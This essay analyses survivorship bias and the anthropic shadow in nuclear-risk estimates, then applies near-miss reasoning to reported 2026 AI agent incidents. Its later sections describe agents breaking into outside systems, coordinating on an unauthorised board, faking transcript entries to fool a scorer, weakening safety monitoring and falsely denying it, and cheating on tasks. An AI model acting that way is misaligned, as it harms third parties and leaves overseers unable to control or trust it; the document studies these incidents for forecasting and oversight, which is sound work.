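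People often confuse survivorship bias with observer selection. *we live in the luckiest timeline*, an essay that lists many nuclear close calls, uses the term "survivorship bias" for an argument about observer selection. It argues that because we could only ever find ourselves in a world that survived, our survival is almost no evidence about the risk. Survivorship bias certainly affects near-miss stories, and forecasters can partly correct for it, but it is disputed whether observer selection distorts the estimates at all.

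### Why every near miss has a rescuer

The classic example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Returning bombers had holes only where a plane could be hit and still fly home, so the places without holes were the ones that needed armour. The Daily Parker's *The Athropic Shadow* (2018) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* that compares our planet to one of those bombers.

Near-miss stories have a similar gap, since in each of them somebody stopped the danger, such as Petrov, Arkhipov, or Captain Bassett on Okinawa. Turchin's *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* gives two of the stories anniversaries, Arkhipov day on 27 October and Bordne and Bassett day on 28 October.

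Suppose 100 false alarms reach a duty officer, who stops 50 of them. The other 50 go to a superior, who stops 45, and the last five lead to war. Anyone who hears only about the 95 that ended safely will find that the superior stopped every alarm that got past the duty officer, although five of the 50 got through. The last barrier always has a perfect record in a collection of near misses, because the collection leaves out the cases where that barrier failed.

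Later accounts can also make an incident look more dangerous than it was. An account usually ends when somebody stops the alarm from going further, so it leaves out the people who might have stopped it later. Accounts often present Petrov as the last barrier against war, although there were several levels of command above him.

A forecaster can correct the count by adding the cases that ended badly, as American reactor analysts did when they counted Three Mile Island alongside Davis-Besse. There are no such cases to add for nuclear war between great powers, so survivorship bias does little harm to the count itself. The bigger problem is that nobody can compare Petrov with an officer in the same position who made the wrong decision and started a war.

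Few people could have told that officer's story anyway, because the command centre's staff and the leaders who ordered the launch would probably have been among the first to die. Survivors far away would have known about the war, but they might never have learned that a false alarm started it.

Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) has an example that helps to separate the two effects. A man called David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all ten had reached 100, that would have been good evidence for the diet. The dispute over observer selection is largely about which of these groups our own world resembles.

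### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that past catastrophes look rarer than they are, because the worst ones would have left no observers. Suppose that on each of 1,000 planets, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in some long period, and the inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. The volcano erupts on 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves people on 550 planets, of which only 50, or 9.1 percent, have an eruption in their past.

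If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that observers survive it, the share of surviving worlds with the catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happens and observers survive. The denominator is the total chance that observers survive, either because nothing happened (1 − P) or because the catastrophe happened and they survived it (PQ). Dividing P by this fraction gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. In the example it is 0.5 divided by 0.091, or 5.5, so they say the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate. For rarer eruptions the factor rises towards 1/Q, which is ten here. If nobody could survive an eruption, the factor would be infinite, and they conclude that we could then learn nothing about the probability from history.

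Ćirković and colleagues' main real-world example is impact craters. According to the *Atlantic* article in The Daily Parker, the Earth has 100-mile craters from the past billion years but no 600-mile ones, and no inhabited planet could have one that recent. Ćirković and colleagues therefore recommend evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived, such as telescope surveys of nearby asteroids or counts of exploding stars in other galaxies. They also reject the well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. They reply that even if such a collision could destroy the Earth, we could only observe a history in which none had.

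They write mostly about natural hazards, and think we can learn little from the distant past about dangers that people create. Others have extended the argument to nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes a common reply to the claim that mutual assured destruction kept the peace. The reply is that success was the only result of the Cold War anyone could have observed, so we don't know how well deterrence worked. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* goes further and argues that our survival since 1945 is misleading and the many close calls make a nuclear catastrophe more credible.

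Even if the argument is right, it makes little difference to a count of near misses. For a nuclear crisis, Q is 1 − p, the chance that the crisis does not end in catastrophe. A crisis with a closeness of 10 percent has a Q of 0.9, so the factor is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. At most a tenth of such crises would be missing from survivors' records.

The argument matters much more for p. If survival is no evidence, a forecaster can't lower p after a run of incidents that ended safely. The ten near misses in the earlier Beta example would then add 1.25 percent a year to the risk of war instead of 0.63 percent.

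### Why survival still counts as evidence

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He says it is, but five of the seven people he asked at or around a conference said it isn't.

Anyone who discusses the Cold War today has survived it, however dangerous it was, so the probability of survival given that the discussion is taking place is 1. That fact can mislead forecasters, who want to know how dangerous the Cold War was, given that we survived. Suppose the Cold War was equally likely to have been dangerous, with a 1 percent chance that humanity would survive, or safer, with a 90 percent chance. Survival is 90 times as likely in the safer case, so learning that we survived lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 50 percent to 1 in 91, or about 1.1 percent.

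Critics of the anthropic shadow sometimes make the same point with two six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five. A player picks one at random, spins the cylinder, fires at their own head and survives. They must then spin and fire again, but may switch guns first. If survival were no evidence about which gun they had picked, they would have no reason to prefer either one. But players who always keep the same gun survive both rounds 36 percent of the time, while those who always switch survive only 14 percent of the time. Survivors therefore do better if they treat their survival as evidence that they picked the safer gun, even though players who died can't draw any conclusions.

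Surviving doesn't prove that the risk was low. In *datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws while climbing without a rope and says after a few months that it must be safe. We already had strong reasons to think the hobby dangerous, and a few months without an accident is too little evidence to overcome them. That is a better reply than pointing out that a dead juggler couldn't say it was safe.

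The essay concludes that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower our estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war. The chance of 62 years without nuclear war is 94 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and 54 percent if it is 1 percent. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely beforehand should now assign the lower one a probability of 64 percent.

### How the two effects cancel

Thomas accepts the formula for the anthropic shadow and agrees that survivors of a dangerous world will usually find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But a long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. He argues that these two effects cancel exactly, so the observed frequency is still a fair guide to the true rate.

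An example with two kinds of planet makes the cancellation easier to see. The chance of an eruption in each period is 10 percent on quiet planets and 50 percent on violent ones. On both, an eruption leaves survivors one time in ten.

| | Quiet planets | Violent planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after ten periods | 389,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of those with exactly one past eruption | 9.9% | 38.6% |
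| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 38,700 | 980 |

Suppose geologists on an inhabited planet find one eruption in ten periods. The odds are 40 to 1 that their planet is quiet. That history is about four times as common among survivors on violent planets as among survivors on quiet ones, but violent planets are about 150 times less likely to have any survivors. If the geologists looked only at the third row, they would leave out this difference in survival and think their planet was probably violent.

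Someone who tossed a coin ten times and got one head would reach the same odds of 40 to 1, because a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads gives exactly one head 39 percent of the time, and a fair coin does so 1 percent of the time. Once the geologists know how many eruptions there were, learning that none was fatal gives them evidence about Q but no further evidence about P.

The factor of 5.5 is therefore correct, but it compares P with the frequency that survivors should expect to find if they already know P. A forecaster has to estimate P from a known frequency. Thomas calls confusing these two problems a form of base-rate neglect, like that of a doctor who interprets a positive test without considering how rare the disease is.

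He also considers the objection that we, unlike the person tossing the coin, could never have observed the other outcome. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars. Jill would still be alive if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so her own survival does not distort the record she sees, and she can count the Earth's survival as evidence. Jack can know everything that Jill knows about the Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is evidence about volcanoes. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill.

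Thomas finds the same error in later work. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's survival for about 200,000 years to estimate how often natural disasters would wipe out a species like ours. That record supports a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. But they worried that intelligent observers might need a long time to evolve, in which case any observers would find a long safe period behind them. In the extreme case where observers need the full 200,000 years, the researchers' correction for this leaves no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that they took for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, when that survival was most of the evidence. Including it restores the original estimate.

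I find the argument about Jack and Jill convincing for a single planet, but it rests on Thomas's view that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers disagree, and their alternatives provide the strongest case for the anthropic shadow.

### Which observer might you have been?

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers in your world, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat a world as more likely to be yours in proportion to the number of observers it has.

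Self-sampling and self-indication both have strange consequences. Suppose humanity will have either 200 billion members in total or 200 trillion, with even odds, and you learn that you are among the first 200 billion. Self-sampling makes the smaller total 1,000 times as likely as the larger one, which is a version of the "doomsday argument". Self-indication cancels this effect, but it also makes universes with more observers more likely before any astronomical evidence is considered.

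They agree in the Cold War example. Suppose a billion people live before the Cold War and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Half of the people in any surviving world, dangerous or safer, live after the Cold War. Under self-sampling, this half is a factor on both sides of the odds and cancels, so the odds against the dangerous world are still 90 to 1.

Under self-indication, the dangerous world starts with a probability of 35 percent instead of 50, because it is likely to have fewer people. An observer then learns a little less from surviving, but the final answer is again 1.1 percent.

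The anthropic shadow can return if many worlds exist. Suppose there are a million planets like ours, and cold wars are either dangerous on all of them or safer on all of them. About 10,000 planets survive in the first case and 900,000 in the second. The table gives the probability that cold wars are dangerous, as judged by someone who started with even odds and lives after a cold war.

| Rule | One planet | A million planets |
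|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after a cold war | 1.1% | 50% |

In the last row, the reference class includes only people who live after a cold war. With a million planets, such people will almost certainly exist whether cold wars are dangerous or safe, so being one of them isn't evidence for either. With one planet, even this narrow class doesn't restore the shadow, because a dangerous cold war would probably have left no one in it. The shadow then returns only if we insist that our own existence never counts as evidence, as the player who was indifferent between the two revolvers did.

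*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* relies on the existence of many worlds, so its argument requires something like the bottom right-hand cell. Even if the other worlds exist, the choice of reference class is hard to defend. Why the class should exclude everyone who lived before the Cold War is unclear, as is whether it should start in 1945, 1962 or 1991. Nick Bostrom, one of the three people who proposed the shadow, argued in his book *Anthropic Bias* that such reasoning is scientifically respectable only when the answer doesn't depend much on the reference class. Here the choice of class changes the answer from 2 to 50 percent.

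### Most nuclear wars would leave somebody to ask

So far the calculations have assumed that a nuclear war would kill everyone. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* objects that such a war would not cause human extinction. According to *we've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, estimates suggest that an all-out war with today's arsenals would kill around 70 percent of the world's population. In the essay's view, even a war with the much larger Cold War arsenals would probably have left survivors.

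The shadow is much weaker when a catastrophe leaves survivors, even under the rule that favours it most. Suppose again that there are a million planets, and that the reference class is people who live after a cold war. Nuclear war breaks out on 99 percent of the planets if cold wars are dangerous and on 10 percent if they are safer, and each war leaves 30 percent of the population alive. If cold wars are dangerous, only 3 percent of the people who live after one have no nuclear war in their past, compared with 97 percent if cold wars are safer. Our own cold war ended without nuclear war, which is therefore strong evidence that cold wars are safer and lowers the probability that they are dangerous from 50 to about 3 percent.

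In other words, if the Cold War had been extremely dangerous, we should expect to be living among the ruins.

A commenter on *nuclear war anthropics*, a discussion of this question, replies that survivors would be preoccupied with other things. A war would destroy universities and the internet, and the commenter guesses that one with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in observer selection. If the reference class contains only people who ask this question, one tenth replaces the 30 percent, and the probability of the dangerous case rises to about 8 percent. Restricting the class this way seems designed to save the argument, but the probability is still far below 50 percent.

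Another commenter compares a family in Washington with someone whose ancestors lived in New Zealand. The family would almost certainly have died in a nuclear war, so the commenter thinks the long peace should be weaker evidence about the risk of war for them than for the New Zealander. The commenter thinks the family should even distrust the New Zealander's report, as people would distrust a drug company that might be hiding bad results.

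But the New Zealander is a real-life version of Jill. The family and the New Zealander can read the same history books, and a New Zealander would have had no reason to hide a nuclear war. If Thomas is right, the two should agree about the risk. It would be odd if two well-informed people needed different estimates of the chance of war next year because one of them had grandparents in Washington.

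The anthropic shadow is therefore a weak reason to raise an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. It is a stronger reason to raise estimates for catastrophes that would kill everyone, but only for people who also accept many worlds and a narrow reference class.

### Near misses as a test of luck

According to *How good is humanity at coordination?*, people in the effective altruism movement tend to react to the nuclear record in one of two ways. Some doubt that humanity can handle dangerous technology because there have been so many near misses. Others conclude that humanity is good at handling it because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If survival was mostly luck, near misses should be common and severe for a world that has had no nuclear war, so one way to choose between these views is to check whether they are.

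Suppose one country has 1,000 false alarms, of which 30 reach senior commanders and one reaches the head of government. About 3 percent get through each stage. If the last stage works as well as the others, the expected number of wars is 0.03, so peace would be unsurprising. In another country, 300 of the 1,000 alarms reach senior commanders and 90 reach the head of government. If 30 percent get through the last stage too, the expected number of wars is 27, and the chance of having none is less than one in a trillion. If that country had no war, either its last stage was exceptionally good or it was extraordinarily lucky.

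The published American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 are more like the first country's, since very few got past the first stage and none is known to have reached the last. That is evidence against extreme luck, at least for American false alarms in those years. The test doesn't work for crises, because there have been too few like 1962 to see how quickly their number falls from one stage to the next.

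Turchin applied a rougher version of the test to all the nuclear near misses he knew of, which he put at more than ten but fewer than a hundred. In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, he wrote that since other industries have a hundred or more near misses for every accident, we cannot conclude that observer selection explains the absence of nuclear war. But his summary adds that if many more near misses are hidden, war was very likely and we live in an improbable world.

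Both statements can follow from the same ratio. At one war for every 100 near misses, the chance of no war is about 61 percent with 50 near misses and 0.7 percent with 500. The test can therefore support either statement, depending on a guess about how many incidents remain undisclosed.

The distortion also depends on how close the near misses came to catastrophe. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a December 2021 podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, said she would have given many of the famous near misses about a 25 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. But there were so many that, taken together, her estimates made the absence of nuclear war very surprising, so she began to doubt them. Her guest, Ord, agreed that such a result suggests the estimates are wrong. *Nuclear war anthropics* asks why neither of them mentioned observer selection, which might also explain why estimates that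 seem plausible individually imply too much danger together.

Exaggerated estimates are the better explanation. Peace after ten independent near misses is about 15 times as likely if each had a 2 percent chance of ending in war as if each had a 25 percent chance. A forecaster would therefore need strong separate evidence that the incidents came close to war to keep the higher figure.

Observer selection doesn't explain a long run of narrow escapes very well, either. A commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* argues that if either a small miracle or a much greater one could have saved you, you should expect that it was the small one. Suppose a dangerous world could survive by having a quiet century (a 5 percent chance) or by winning ten even bets in a row (about a 0.1 percent chance). About 50 times as many survivors would have had the quiet century as won the ten bets. People who find ten escapes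 in their past that look like even bets should therefore suspect that the odds were better than even, whatever they think about observer selection.

A short list of near misses doesn't prove that a world was safe. On the violent planets in the earlier example, an average of five eruptions would occur in ten periods if life always survived, but survivors would find only 0.9. Survivors on quiet planets would find 0.1. So survivors of a dangerous world find more near misses than survivors of a safe one, but still fewer than the true rate would suggest.

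The test is weakest when most of the danger came from a single incident. If every incident other than the Cuban missile crisis was nearly harmless, the list of near misses would look the same whether the crisis had a 40 percent chance of ending in nuclear war or a 5 percent chance. The peaceful ending is only modest evidence for the lower figure. A forecaster therefore has to rely mainly on the tapes, files and testimony to judge how dangerous the crisis was.

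## What is known of AI near misses, and who tells it

Forecasters waited decades for much of the evidence about Cold War near misses. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed, usually within weeks or months, that their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The systems were AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks by issuing commands to a computer. An agent's run leaves a transcript of its commands and the reasoning it writes down, so nobody has to rely on witnesses' memories. But the company whose agent misbehaved owns the transcripts and largely decides what to publish.

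### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 11 July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into its servers during a test of their hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, on an exercise from a set called ExploitGym, but many of the exercises were impossible. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

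Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company admitted its part the next day. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the board existed. Their staff rebuilt the affected server, which accidentally erased the messages on it.

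The break-in itself is almost certain (r is close to 1), because the records of two companies with different interests agree. Hugging Face reported that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and METR found the same date in OpenAI's transcripts.

The agents' motive was harder to establish. In July, The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account described a theft of solutions to the exercises. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

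### How soon the public heard

The Australian case took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. It waited another four weeks before emailing the responsible agency, at an address meant for tips from the public.

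The agency's staff first looked at the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported the prime minister's anger at the delay. Government staff had meanwhile worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so the government, like the company, was trying to manage the news.

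OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Suppose that if the agent had read them, there was a 15 percent chance that the review would miss this and a 5 percent chance that OpenAI would hide it. OpenAI would then make the same statement 20 percent of the time if the agent had read the records, and nearly always if it had not. A forecaster who had put the chance that the agent read them at 10 percent should lower it to about 2 percent.

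Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own transcripts two days after OpenAI's admission and published what it found a week later, on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

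The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August because it was gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, which had not yet begun. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

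| Incident | When it happened | Who told the public | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's part |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | The Australian government | About three months |
| Three Claude incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
| Fourth Claude incident | January 2026 | Anthropic | About eight months |

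Two other companies confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. The confirmations are good evidence that the break-ins happened, but much weaker evidence of how serious they were.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that the company had discovered or disclosed them months later. OpenAI rated two of the newest four as critical. It tightened its safeguards after July, which may explain why few cases date from later months, but it may also not have found the later ones yet.

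Outsiders had pushed OpenAI towards this list. On 4 September researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later, Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) covered the next batch of cases.

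### Logs instead of memories

Petrov left no log of the 1983 false alarm, whereas METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and a copy of the message board. But OpenAI supplied all this material and chose the dates that METR could investigate. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. METR also did not investigate what the agents did to OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

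The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts the company had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more transcripts. To test whether the larger set was complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. This test is useful, but it could not reveal an agent missing from both the transcripts and the board.

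OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cuts METR pointed out. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgements during drafting and editing. Forecasters can therefore put more weight on METR's factual findings than on its choice of emphasis.

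The agents expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests like this one. It argued that agents capable of hiding something large would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. That seems reasonable, but METR could not rule out tampering that left no trace.

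Cold War incidents usually have too few documents, but METR had more than people could read in six days. It used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had also run on that model. The reading agents once reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. Another time, one summarised an attacking agent's malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR checked what it could by hand, but it was less confident in its findings than it would have been for a simpler incident.

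### What an AI's account of itself is worth

The commands in a genuine transcript record what an agent did at the time it did it. The reasoning that the agent writes between commands is equally immediate, but it should be treated as testimony, because a model may write down reasons that did not drive its behaviour. This is why Anthropic had to revise its account of the Claude incidents.

In each of the four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values.

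Anthropic then tested the explanation by rerunning the model from points in the middle of the transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. In September Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it had written.

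Invented numbers show why the reruns deserved more weight than the model's words. Suppose a model that had honestly mistaken the internet for a simulation would say so in its transcript 95 percent of the time, and a model making excuses would say the same 80 percent of the time. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance of an honest mistake at only 54 percent. Suppose also that an honestly mistaken model would ignore the clearer evidence in the reruns 20 percent of the time, and one making excuses would ignore it 80 percent of the time. Seeing the model ignore that evidence should lower the chance of an honest mistake to 23 percent.

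A rerun can also cast doubt on a reassuring outcome. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured by another of the incidents, in which its newest model stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real. The same model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped in the original incident by chance.

Asking a model to explain itself afterwards is even less reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the reply. A model questioned after an incident usually has only the transcript to go on, whereas John Dean, whose testimony Neisser compared with the tapes, had been in the room and remembered some of what happened.

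On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. If guilty agents deny an act about as often as innocent ones, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Forlini describes the case of 6 October, in which a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

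An agent's written reasoning is more informative when it counts against the agent. Before one OpenAI agent used a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, it wrote that it might not have permission. During the Hugging Face attack, another wrote that the agents' actions were arguably unauthorised. An agent that had misunderstood its instructions would have little reason to write either. METR noticed that the agents tried to falsify their commands but made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it. If a company rewarded or punished models for what they wrote there, the reasoning would be much weaker evidence.

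Persuasive reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Records of actions have been more reliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent's efforts could have fooled even a user who looked more closely, but none effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

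### What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outside bodies. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework as a way to meet new rules in California and the European Union. Yet in September the company wrote that it was "past time" to decide when and how to share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

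Legal reporting duties don't cover many near misses. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls can count without an injury if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at a statistics portal would probably not qualify. The act also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so forecasters may never hear about some incidents that the state knows of.

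The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts tests like OpenAI's outside the act, according to The Next Web. American reactor operators, by contrast, have to report faults that harmed nobody.

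Companies also have reasons to disclose less than the law allows. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed break-ins by their agents. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so bad news can now lower its share price.

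An admission this damaging to a company is very probably true, but the company's reassurances deserve less trust, since a company under threat of a lawsuit would want to offer them whether or not they were true. Anthropic's July statement, for instance, listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including the explanation Anthropic withdrew in September.

One company's disclosure can encourage others to disclose, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic. Victims and testers may also report an incident before the company does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

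### Staff and embedded assessors

California's act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not protect them for talking to journalists. None of the incidents described above became public through a whistleblower or a former employee, although a team at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May. Staff silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened at a company.

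The most prominent testimony from a former insider concerns the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, not a near miss. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and acknowledged that much of his case against Altman had been second-hand. When a former employee describes an AI incident, a forecaster should ask whether that account is second-hand too, since someone who read the transcript of the incident is a far better witness than someone who heard about it from a colleague. Investigators could check the account against the transcript if the company still had it and let them look.

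The Decoder reported in July that METR had urged companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently on agreed subjects, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

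Assessors already working inside a company when something goes wrong could read the transcripts before the company settles on an explanation, but they may be unable to publish the evidence that persuaded them. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers knew that evidence was missing, but they had to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

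## What AI near misses say about the chance of an AI catastrophe

The transcripts leave little doubt about what AI agents did in 2026, so reliability, r, is close to 1 for the main incidents. The other terms in the sum are less certain. AI incidents are easier to count than nuclear ones, but how close each came to catastrophe is much harder to judge.

### Incidents per year and incidents per run

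A yearly rate works tolerably well for nuclear false alarms because the number of radars and missiles changes slowly, but the number of AI agents in use can multiply within a year. Suppose serious incidents rise from 4 to 20 a year while agent runs rise tenfold. There are then five times as many incidents, but each run is half as likely to cause one. We need the yearly count to estimate the total risk, and the rate per run to tell whether agents are becoming safer.

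Anthropic's searches for break-ins by its Claude models show how much the denominator matters. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the searches found almost the same incidents. All four happened in hacking tests that a setup mistake had left connected to the internet. The most useful denominator would be the number of tests with that mistake, which is probably far smaller than either total.

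Forecasters also have to decide what counts as one incident. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they worked together through a message board, so this was one incident.

### What a cheating rate measures

Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, so the rates have a clear denominator. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

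Every model faced the same scenarios, so a gap that wide is almost certainly real. Small gaps could easily be due to chance, because Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario only five times. If that came to 250 runs per model, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean two cheats, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.9 percent.

Most cheating is not a near miss, because it could not have led to a catastrophe. In one of Gray Swan's runs, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Reactor analysts use pump failures in routine tests to estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but they don't count each failure as a precursor to a meltdown. Forecasters can likewise use cheating rates to estimate how often an agent's own restraint will fail.

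In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of worse behavior to come when more is at stake. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, since agents that were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked ended up breaking into a real company. Still, a model that cheats ten times as often as another isn't necessarily ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

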